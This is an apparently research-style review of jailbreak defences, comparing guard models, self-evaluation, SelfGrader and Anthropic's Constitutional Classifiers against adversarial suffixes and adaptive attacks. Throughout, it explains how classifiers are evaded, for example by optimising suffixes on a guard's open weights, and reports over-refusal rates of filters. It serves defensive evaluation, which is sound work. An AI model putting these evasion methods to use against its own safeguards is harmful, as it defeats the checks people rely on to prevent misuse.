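| OpenAI's moderation service | – | – | 46% | 51% |
| SelfGrader | 98% | 100% | – | – |
| GuardrailAgent | – | – | 81% | 94% |

The comparison between the two studies isn't exact, partly because they used different requests. Chang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 and counted an attack as detected if a filter flagged either the prompt or the answer, except for Prompt Guard, which reads only prompts. Zhang and colleagues' figures cover only the prompt.

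Even so, Prompt Guard went from detecting nearly all attacks of the same kind to missing most of them, depending on the model the suffix was made for. This is a problem for any detector that learns what attacks look like, because a search on a new model can produce suffixes that look different. Llama Guard's rates vary much less, which would make sense if it mostly responds to the request and not to the suffix.

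A detection rate of 62% doesn't show why the guard missed the other 38%. The suffix may have hidden the harm, or the guard may have accepted the same requests without any suffix. Testing each request with and without the suffix would show which happened. If the guard accepts the requests even without the suffix, a better guard would need a better understanding of harm rather than more examples of suffixes.

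Checking answers instead of prompts didn't stop all the attacks either. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GCG obtained harmful answers from Vicuna-13B for 89% of requests without a filter, 37% when Llama Guard checked prompts and 42% when it checked answers. Even when a harmful answer is readable, the filter still has to recognise it as harmful.

False positives were rare on ordinary prompts. When Llama Guard checked prompts in the tests with Llama-3-8B, it flagged 0.4% of general instructions, no mathematics or programming tasks, and 5.4% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% of the general instructions and 2.5% of the harmful-sounding prompts.

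### Asking an ordinary model to judge

A company may not need a specially trained guard model. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary chat models whether a text was harmful. The evaluator could be another copy of the target model. They tested 100 harmful requests with suffixes optimised against the target model only, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

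The attack succeeded on 95% of requests to an undefended Vicuna-7B, and on none when a second copy of Vicuna checked the prompts. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 did equally well as evaluators. Llama Guard 2 let through 8%, and OpenAI's moderation service let through 85%.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a suffix can make a model produce harmful text without affecting its ability to recognise harmful text, which would help guard models. However, the models they tested as evaluators may have flagged text partly because it looked strange. When harmless requests were followed by an adversarial suffix, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 88%. Vicuna also flagged 91% of harmless requests followed by the plain text that the suffix search starts from, which isn't an attack.

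This matters little for the static test, since ordinary users rarely paste in adversarial suffixes. But if the evaluators rely on strange text to detect attacks, a readable suffix might get past them more easily. Llama Guard 2 is a version of Llama 3 with extra training in recognising harm, yet it did worse than ordinary Llama 3. Reliance on strange text could explain part of this difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that the extra training made Llama Guard 2 worse at classifying unnatural text.

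General models are not reliable judges in every setting. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three small open models on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The models caught 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless text around the answers reversed 57% to 100% of the correct harmful verdicts, depending on the model. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped. The models in Brown and colleagues' prompt tests also had an easier task, because the harmful requests were short and explicit.

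### Suffixes aimed at the guard

All the results for GCG so far come from static tests. But an attacker who has a guard's weights can search for a suffix that changes the guard's verdict. Kumar and colleagues did this to their own small DistilBERT filter in 2023 and cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

Gao did the same to a much larger model in June 2026, the 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier. Researchers use it to decide whether an attack has succeeded, which is the same task an output filter performs. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and adding harmless text around them changed only 3.4% of its correct harmful verdicts. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to optimise a suffix for each answer, 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts changed from harmful to harmless (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 86%).

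The search was smaller than a typical GCG search, so a longer one would probably change more verdicts. The harmful text stayed the same. Two people checked a random sample of 80 answers whose verdicts had changed across the study's attacks, and all 80 were still harmful.

Gao's result shows how easily a guard can misjudge an answer, but it isn't the success rate of a complete attack, because Gao added the suffixes directly to existing answers. A real attacker can't edit an answer before the filter reads it, so they would have to get the target model to write the suffix.

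Brown and colleagues tested complete attacks, in which the suffix had to make the target model comply and also get past the evaluator. The table gives the highest success rate among the several methods they tried against each evaluator, with Vicuna-7B as the target model.

| Evaluator | Text it reads | Suffix aimed at the target model only | Evaluator attacked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Prompt | 0% | 59% |
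| Vicuna-7B | Answer | 0% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both | 3% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | Prompt | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | Both | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Both | 7% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Both | 21% | 28% |

The paper also gives 83% as the static result for Llama Guard 2. This is probably a copying error, because elsewhere the paper gives 83% as the figure for OpenAI's moderation service.

Every attack success rate was still below the 95% for Vicuna without an evaluator. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that self-evaluation helps even under attack, which is true for the attacks they tried. They acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible, and in some cases the evaluator contributed very little. For example, one suffix made Llama 2 misclassify every harmful prompt, and the attack succeeded only 27% of the time because the same suffix usually failed to make Vicuna comply.

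The protection in that case came from the difficulty of finding one suffix that both jailbreaks the model and gets past the guard. A separate guard has this advantage, but a better search may reduce it. In the test where Vicuna read only the answers, it caught none of the harmful ones, so hiding the prompt from the evaluator did not prevent the attack.

### SelfGrader and its 0% result

Zhang and colleagues report a much better result with SelfGrader, a guard that asks a language model to grade a prompt on a numerical scale, with several graded examples for guidance. SelfGrader averages all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than using the number the model writes.

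Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 9, with 9 the most harmful, and the model gives a probability of 70% to 9, 20% to 5 and 10% to 0. The harmfulness score is then

0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.3

SelfGrader also has the model rate how harmless the prompt is, on a scale where 9 is completely harmless. If that score is 2.1, reversing the scale gives 9 − 2.1 = 6.9. The final score is the average of 7.3 and 6.9, or 7.1. The guard blocks the prompt because 7.1 is above the midpoint of 4.5.

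Asking both questions greatly reduces false positives. SelfGrader flagged 29.3% of harmless prompts on average when it used only the harmfulness score, but 1.9% when it used both scores. The graded examples matter even more for detection. Without them, the pass rate across six kinds of attack rose from 2.5% to 70.3%.

The researchers tested SelfGrader against an adaptive attacker using random search, which tries changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the verdict the attacker wants more likely. They attached the resulting suffixes to handwritten jailbreaks, and none got past SelfGrader (a 0% attack success rate).

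The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of attack also did badly against other guards. The optimised suffixes lowered the pass rate of handwritten jailbreaks against Llama Guard from 56.2% to 47.1%, so the attack isn't a strong test of any guard. Against SelfDefend, which asks a language model to identify any harmful part of the prompt, the suffixes raised the pass rate only from 26.0% to 29.2%. SelfGrader had already blocked all but 1.3% of the jailbreaks without a suffix.

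The attack was also poorly matched to SelfGrader's scoring. It searched for suffixes that make the model answer "0", which means the prompt is safe on the harmfulness scale but dangerous on the harmlessness scale. A suffix that favours "0" therefore pushes the two scales towards opposite verdicts, and the effects largely cancel out. This is an advantage over a guard with a single "safe" token, but the test doesn't show whether an attack designed for both scores would fail.

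SelfGrader did less well against an attack in which a language model wrote and revised the prompts. The attack had a pass rate of 20% and a success rate of 6% with SelfGrader, compared with pass rates of 46% with Llama Guard and 93% with Prompt Guard.

### Why the results differ so much

The difference between Gao's 70% and Zhang and colleagues' 0% comes partly from access to the classifier's weights. Gao used the weights to calculate which changes would help. Random search doesn't calculate gradients, so it has to find useful changes by trial and error. Access also helps to explain why GPT-4 did so well in the self-evaluation tests. Its weights are secret, so Brown and colleagues couldn't use GCG to optimise a suffix against it and had to transfer one from another model.

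The guard's prompt template probably matters too. In an ordinary chat, the model starts its answer almost immediately after the suffix, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes work mainly through the few tokens in between. A guard's template usually puts more instructions between the user's text and the verdict, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this surrounding text weakened their suffixes. But the templates of open guard models are public, so an attacker can include the whole template in the search. When Gao ran the classifier with its official template, most of the attacks still worked.

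A larger search budget generally helps the attacker, though it is unclear how much. The attack failed in nine of Gao's 30 cases, and in all nine the classifier still gave a probability of at least 93% that the answer was harmful. Those cases may need a much longer search or a different attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that researchers should test defences against attackers who adapt to them.

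The white-box results are the relevant ones for a company that uses an open guard model, because an attacker can download the same weights and test suffixes on them. Training a private version might help, but only if suffixes transfer poorly from the open version to the private one. Gao leaves transfer between judges to future work. Ghosh and colleagues proposed choosing among several guards partly at random, so that an attacker doesn't know which one will check the prompt. They hadn't yet tested this against attacks, and a suffix that worked on every guard would defeat it.

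## A 2026 test of attacks against the whole pipeline

Most of the tests of guard models so far measured one check at a time. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole pipeline, with checks on both prompts and answers, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried. This finding holds up fairly well for the two suffix attacks they tested. The filter did much worse in the study's only adaptive test, which used a different kind of attack.

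### Requests, attacks and filters

Xin and colleagues merged five collections of harmful requests and removed near-duplicates, leaving 417 requests. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks how to make a bomb, and its harmless counterpart asks how bomb technology has changed in recent decades.

They ran ten attacks against seven target models, though not every attack against every model. Five were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. All seven date from 2023 or 2024. They used GPT-4 to judge whether an answer fulfilled the harmful request.

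The six filters were Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. InjecGuard is a small detector of injected instructions. o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model, which the researchers asked whether a text was harmful. GradSafe computes gradients for a prompt inside a Llama 2 model and looks for a pattern typical of jailbreaks, so it can't check answers. The other five checked both the prompt and the answer. The researchers never combined two different filters.

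The test included two suffix attacks, but not GCG. The one most similar to GCG puts the request into a handwritten template and uses random search to find a suffix. The paper calls it "Adaptive", but it adapts to the target model, not to the filter. The other, AdvPrompter, is a language model trained to write readable suffixes.

### Results for the suffix attacks

Without a filter, the random-search attack succeeded 99% of the time on Mistral-7B, an open model, and AdvPrompter succeeded 46% of the time. The table gives both attacks' pass rates with each filter. The last two columns show how each filter did on the plain requests, with no attack.

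| Filter | Pass rate, random search | Pass rate, AdvPrompter | Plain harmful requests detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% | 6% | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 31% | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 22% | 8% | 97% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros for random search are weaker evidence about suffixes than they seem. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of the plain harmful requests but 100% of the random-search prompts. The added text must have made the requests easier to detect, but either the handwritten template or the suffix could be the cause.

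AdvPrompter is a better test of a suffix alone. Detection fell from 96% of the plain requests to 93% of AdvPrompter's prompts for Llama Guard, from 77% to 67% for the moderation service, and from 47% to 22% for InjecGuard. These results help show whether guards miss such prompts because of the suffix or because they don't recognise the request, which the earlier GCG tests left open. For the moderation service, the request seems to matter more, since it missed 23% of requests without a suffix. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether a filter missed the same requests both times.

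The results on the other four open models were similar. Across all five, AdvPrompter's pass rate was 4% to 7% with Llama Guard and 21% to 31% with the moderation service.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) come closer to testing GCG. They added one ready-made universal suffix to 100 harmful requests. Without a filter, the suffix succeeded 32% of the time on Vicuna-7B. A guard model with eight billion parameters blocked 98% of the requests both with and without the suffix, and no attack succeeded. A perplexity filter blocked every prompt with the suffix, but none of 100 prompts from an attack that uses fluent sentences.

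### False positives and Prompt Guard's perfect score

Prompt Guard flagged every harmful request, but it also flagged every harmless one, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

The probable cause is that Xin and colleagues added together Prompt Guard's separate scores for jailbreaks and injected instructions, then applied the total to users' requests. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* recommends only the jailbreak score for messages from users, because users are supposed to give instructions. The injection score is for web pages and other outside material, where an instruction is suspicious. In its own tests, Meta measured false positive rates of 0.4% to 5.3%, and Zhang and colleagues found similarly low rates. Meta now tells developers to use Prompt Guard 2 instead.

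This weakens the claim that nearly every attack is detected by at least one filter, because Prompt Guard is often the one that detects it. The claim also assumes that a company can choose its filter after seeing the attack. A company that ran all six filters would block every harmless request in this test.

Excluding Prompt Guard, the best detector was o3, which let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of attack and target model. Its false positive rate of 14% was more than twice Llama Guard's 6%. Both false positive rates should be lower in ordinary use, because the test's harmless requests are deliberately close to harmful ones. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one request labelled harmless is for a social media thread on the most common ways people commit suicide, which many companies would want a filter to flag.

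### Pass rates and harmful answers

The pass rate also counts attempts that the target model refused, so it is only an upper limit on the share of requests that end in a harmful answer. For AdvPrompter, that share could be from 0% to 31% with the moderation service and from 0% to 6% with Llama Guard.

For eight attacks on Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues report how many attempts passed the filter and how many produced a harmful answer. The two rates can differ widely. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task. Llama Guard let through 20% of its attempts, but only 1% produced a harmful answer. In TAP, a language model writes a prompt and revises it after each reply. The moderation service let through 28% of TAP's attempts, and 27% produced a harmful answer. The two filters had similar pass rates, but far more of the TAP attempts produced harmful answers.

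Zhang and colleagues report both measures for actual GCG attacks. When Llama Guard checked Llama-3-8B's answers, 96% of attempts passed, but only 9% produced a harmful answer. Most of the rest were probably refusals, which a filter should let through. GCG succeeded only 13% of the time without the filter, so the filter still made little difference.

### Checking the prompt or the answer

The same breakdown shows which of the two checks stopped more attacks. The table gives harmful answers per 100 requests on Mistral-7B. The ReNeLLM attack rewords the request and places it inside an innocent-looking task.

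| Attack | No filter | Llama Guard, prompts | Llama Guard, answers | Llama Guard, both | OpenAI, prompts | OpenAI, answers | OpenAI, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| TAP | 98 | 12 | 29 | 8 | 28 | 64 | 27 |
| ReNeLLM | 85 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| CodeChameleon | 42 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 13 | 13 |

Neither checking prompts nor checking answers is better for every attack. CodeChameleon's encrypted requests are hard to detect, but the answers are in plain language, so Llama Guard stopped nearly all of the attack's successes by checking answers. TAP's prompts were easier to detect than the answers to them. The paper's formulas apply the filter to the answer alone, and without the question a filter may fail to identify what the answer is for.

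A suffix attack leaves the request readable, so a check on the prompt should work well against it. AdvPrompter's results fit this expectation. Llama Guard flagged 93% of the prompts but only 48% of the answers, though 48% isn't necessarily a poor result because only 46% of the answers were harmful.

### How much a second check adds

Multiplying two filters' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. In that case, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. Otherwise, they could together miss anywhere from 0%, if they miss entirely different attacks, to 10%, if they miss the same ones.

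Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it from 1% to 3.7%, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to 10%. It would be 0% only if the correlation were about −0.11.

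For the TAP attacks, multiplying the miss rates of the two checks underestimates how many attacks get past both. The moderation service missed 28 of the 98 successful attacks when it checked prompts and 64 when it checked answers. If these misses were independent, about 18 attacks would get past both checks, but 27 did. Checking the answers therefore stopped only one of the 28 attacks that had got past the prompt check. The correlation between misses on prompts and misses on answers is about 0.4 for the moderation service and about 0.3 for Llama Guard.

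Some overlap is expected when the same filter makes both checks. A filter from another company might overlap less, but this is not guaranteed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in most cases where both were wrong.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards shared weaknesses, including a guard model, a perplexity filter and two detectors that use the target model's internal activity. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Many pairs of safeguards had correlations around 0.6, but two runs of the same attack on Vicuna-7B with no safeguard also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any two safeguards also shared a weakness.

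Combining filters also increases false positives. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate measurements of each safeguard implied that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the combination refused 83%. These prompts resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a company still has to test the combination it plans to use.

### Attackers who take the filter into account

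Xin and colleagues ran one small adaptive test, with TAP as the attack, Mistral-7B as the target model and OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. Without the filter, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of requests. With the filter, it succeeded on 28.4% when it ignored the filter's verdicts and 88.3% when it took them into account. The filter therefore stopped about 71% of otherwise successful attacks in the first case and less than 10% in the second.

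With filters, the average number of rounds of revision rose from 2.03 to 3.42. The paper describes this as nearly doubling, although it is an increase of 68%. The researchers conclude that filters "meaningfully raise the cost of jailbreaking", but the extra effort was small, because an automated attack can easily run one or two more rounds.

The comparison may overstate how much adapting to the filter helped the attacker, because the 88.3% may cover only the check on answers, while the 28.4% for the ordinary attack seems to cover the checks on both prompts and answers. According to the paper, the adaptive attack counted as successful if the answer passed the filter, with no mention of the prompt. The 28.4% is close to TAP's result in the main test for both checks, where 27% of attempts produced a harmful answer that got past both and 64% produced one that got past the check on answers alone.

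TAP is also not a suffix attack, and the moderation service was already one of the weaker filters against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model did much better against attackers who took it into account. One of their attacks puts fluent sentences in front of the unchanged request and searches for the best combination. The guard cut that attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 74% to 3%. Another attack, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded against the guard in 19% of attempts with a thirtieth of the search budget.

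A plausible reason for the difference is that the sentence attack leaves the request word for word in the prompt, where the guard can detect it. GCG does this too, which is encouraging for guard models. But unlike Gao's attack, neither of these used the guard's weights. Neither study tested a suffix optimised with gradients from both the target model and the guard, which would be the hardest test for an open guard model.

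### Errors in the published results

Some of Xin and colleagues' figures can't be right, because a pass rate can't be higher than the share of prompts that the input filter missed or the share of answers that the output filter missed. On Mistral-7B, Prompt Guard has a detection rate of 100% but a pass rate of 57% for DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fictional scenes. For ReNeLLM, InjecGuard flags 97% of answers but has a pass rate of 86%.

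One of the errors affects a suffix attack. On GPT-4o, the random-search attack has a success rate of zero, but Llama Guard flags 93% of the answers as harmful. Eight consecutive figures in that row match those in the ReNeLLM row, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

Some figures in the main table also differ from those in the charts. In the table, Prompt Guard catches every CodeChameleon prompt sent to Mistral-7B, but in the appendix it catches none. A chart of the plain requests implies that Llama Guard flagged 10% of the harmless ones and GradSafe flagged 2%, while the table gives 6% and 12%, respectively. The table's figures are more likely to be correct because they are consistent with the accuracy and precision figures beside them.

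The results for the two suffix attacks on Mistral-7B pass these checks, except that GradSafe's detection and pass rates for random search add up to 97% instead of 100%. It is unclear which version of Llama Guard the researchers used, because they describe the original model, built on Llama 2, but link to Llama Guard 3.

### Delay and cost

Xin and colleagues report that checking both the prompt and the answer causes a delay of 0.028 seconds with Llama Guard, 0.455 with the moderation service, 7.22 with o3 and 40.67 with GradSafe. They give these delays in seconds in a table but label some of the same numbers as milliseconds in the text. Seconds must be correct, because a large reasoning model like o3 can't assess a conversation in 7.22 milliseconds.

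Llama Guard's 28 milliseconds seems fast compared with other published timings. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 68 milliseconds per verdict for an eight-billion-parameter guard model and 29 for a one-billion-parameter model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists more than 57 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, even on a newer graphics processor than Xin and colleagues used.

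Prompt Guard's delay is 219 milliseconds, about eight times Llama Guard's, even though Prompt Guard is a far smaller model. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long conversation takes several passes, but that probably explains only part of the difference. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports about 9 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2. Zhang and colleagues also found the original Prompt Guard slower than Llama Guard, at 10.3 seconds compared with 0.7. These timings seem to depend heavily on how the researchers ran each filter, so they are a poor basis for choosing between filters.

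Optimisation can keep a guard model's delay short even with many users. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that handled 5 to 50 requests per second on one processor. The median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of requests took no more than about 60 milliseconds, not counting network delays. The guard gives its verdict in a single token, and the system stores and reuses its processing of the instructions that are the same for every request.

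Running o3 on every exchange would be much harder to justify. At the $0.0096 per exchange that Xin and colleagues paid, a million exchanges would cost $9,600, and each user would wait about seven seconds longer. If o3 checked only the exchanges that Llama Guard flagged, and those were 6% of the total, the cost would fall to about $580. This could remove some false alarms, but it couldn't catch attacks that Llama Guard missed.

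These timings leave out another delay caused by checking answers. If the filter needs the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the target model finishes writing. *ADTGuard* (2026) avoids this by checking each token as the model produces it. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, this added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token answer. The delay is spread across the answer, so the user can start reading almost immediately.

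## Constitutional Classifiers, which can stop an answer midway

A filter that judges only complete answers must either keep the user waiting or risk acting after harmful text has been shown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier that updates its estimate of how harmful an answer is as the target model writes, and stops the answer if that estimate gets too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version in January 2025, and a January 2026 paper described a successor that uses much less computation. Both papers report tests of whole systems against people paid to break them, which few of the academic studies did. But neither reports a direct test with adversarial suffixes, so any conclusions about suffixes drawn from them are partly guesswork.

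### An earlier classifier that did face a suffix search

Some of the same researchers had just worked on the narrower problem of stopping a model from giving useful help with making a bomb (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*). People judged the answers, because an automatic grader could also be used as the filter and would then get a perfect score on its own test.

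The classifier was GPT-4o, instructed to read the prompt and answer together, work through a checklist and give a verdict. A separate program blocked the exchange if any checklist item came out positive or the verdict had the wrong format.

Wang and colleagues also ran a random search for suffixes that would make each classifier accept a harmful answer. The table shows what share of harmless AlpacaEval instructions each classifier would have to refuse to block the successful attacks. They considered a defence broken if that share was above 5%.

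| Classifier | Text it reads | Harmless instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | Prompt and answer | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | Prompt and answer | 23.5% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | Answer | 30.6% |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | Answer | 100% |
| New checklist classifier | Prompt and answer | 0.1% |

In these attacks, the target model had to write the suffix into its own answer. Gao's 2026 test instead added suffixes to finished answers, so it was unclear whether a real attacker could get a model to write them. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5.

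The checklist classifier withstood the search, possibly because it writes out its reasoning first, which leaves the search no single token to target. But one handwritten jailbreak out of 321 beat it every time, and its yes-or-no output left no threshold to tighten. Wang and colleagues blamed the limits of handwritten instructions and suggested training the classifier instead, which Anthropic did next.

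### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining school chemistry.

Anthropic turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful, without training to refuse, wrote prompts for every category and then answered them.
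2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Further programs translated the examples, paraphrased them or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. For some versions, a model also invented new attacks, and Anthropic balanced these with harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects. Together they made up less than 2% of the examples.

Ordinary prompts and answers from outside contractors completed the harmless side.

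Adding examples of the permitted categories improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. These harmless examples help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to keep its false positive rate down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt inside a template and generates a verdict as text. The template includes an instruction to flag completely unintelligible conversations for investigation. This might catch some gibberish suffixes, but a GCG prompt also contains a plain request, so it is only partly unintelligible. The classifier seems more likely to flag the prompt because of that request.

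### Scoring the answer at every token

The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops sending text.

An invented example shows how this works with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives a score for each phrase instead of each token.

| Text added | Score | Highest score so far |
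|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons have | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| a long history. | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| To make this one, | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| you would first | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| need to obtain | 0.63 | Stop |

The system stops the answer before a chemical name appears, because the classifier predicts from the text so far whether the answer will become harmful.

To train it, Sharma and colleagues labelled each complete answer as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). Write p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T for the predictions after each of the answer's T tokens. The training makes this quantity small:

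loss = λ × N + B(y, p₁) + B(y, p₂) + … + B(y, p_T)

B is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It equals −log p if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. N is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier competent as a language model, and λ sets the weight of N.

In the example, the score of 0.02 after the second phrase gives a loss of 3.9 if the answer turns out to be harmful, but only 0.02 if it turns out to be a history lesson. The same opening can appear in the training data with both labels. The loss is then smallest when the score equals the share of answers with that opening that are labelled harmful, so a harmless opening can get a fairly high score merely because harmful answers often start that way.

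There is also a mismatch between training and use. Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later can't restart it, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training on the highest score alone was unstable, because only one token position then teaches the classifier anything. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two. With sₖ as the raw score at token k,

pₖ = (1 − ω) × sₖ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₖ)

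They started with ω at 0 and raised it to 1 over the first three-quarters of the training.

Stopping an answer helps only if it happens early enough. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts on the improved version of the system, the classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the user would have received harmful text before the block. Since at most 3.3% of attempts got through unblocked, late stops made up at least a quarter of all leaks. In an earlier test, in which invited participants attacked a prototype, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. One participant's apparently universal jailbreak depended on this error.

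### The claim about GCG

Sharma and colleagues write that the output classifier "mitigates many prevalent universal jailbreak strategies", naming GCG as one of them. The paper and its appendices report no direct test with GCG suffixes. The automated tests drew some attacks from published collections, including HarmBench, so they may have included a few suffixes, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

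In support, the paper cites *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, which makes a good case for filtering answers instead of relying on training. Models trained never to write "purple" obeyed almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, but with GCG suffixes they avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of suffixes gave complete protection against new ones of the same kind. But when the researchers optimised suffixes against the retrained models, those models avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time. An output filter that searches for the word catches it whatever suffix the prompt contains.

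The reasoning partly carries over to Anthropic's output classifier. This classifier never reads the prompt, which contains the suffix, and the answer must still contain usable instructions for the attack to succeed. Scoring every token adds some protection when the target model writes a suffix into its answer, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, because a string at the end of an answer can't change the scores of the words before it.

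The perfect definition doesn't carry over, because the classifier has only learned from examples which answers would help someone make a chemical weapon, and it can be wrong. Once Brown and colleagues also attacked the evaluator, which read only the answer, their attacks on Vicuna succeeded 67% of the time. Vicuna is a far weaker judge than a classifier trained for the purpose, so I expect Anthropic's to do much better. But the claim about GCG is best read as a well-founded prediction for static suffixes, and it is barely evidence about suffixes optimised against both the target model and the classifier.

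Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could run this harder test, because it has the weights of both models.

### The prototype and the first bounty

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. It invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was built but did not give them the weights. Based on usage logs and a survey, it estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

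Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, though the best participant reached six by combining several attacks.

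This is limited evidence about suffixes, for two reasons. The participants' techniques included role-play, long conversations, coded text and splitting a task into pieces, but the paper's account of them doesn't mention optimised suffixes. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No company could offer a service that refused so much, and such a high refusal rate makes attacks much easier to block.

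Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts to measure how much each part of the system contributed. 14% succeeded against the target model's refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed, so the two filters' misses overlapped much less than the misses of OpenAI's moderation service on TAP attacks. However, these prompts are a skewed sample because the participants wrote them while both classifiers were running.

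Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the bounty asked only for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on some of the questions, he argued, would already show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' reply is in effect that a beginner needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Their illustrative model assumes that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If a jailbreak gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half for the rest, the chance of success per step is

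0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing everything falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about 0.0002%.

In the model, steps are independent and the person never gets a second try, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Someone who notices a failed step can ask again. The model also leaves out people who already have most of the knowledge and lack one piece. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for skilled attackers, and the focus on universal jailbreaks makes most sense for the beginners Anthropic was mainly worried about.

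### The improved version

To make the system usable, Anthropic added more permitted categories, enlarged the training data, reset the thresholds and switched both classifiers to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons. On the automated test of synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

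With the classifiers, the refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. But the errors were concentrated in chemistry. In a set of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the target model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On very difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written by experts, the false positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on easier exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, so part of the problem is that a small model doesn't understand advanced chemistry well enough.

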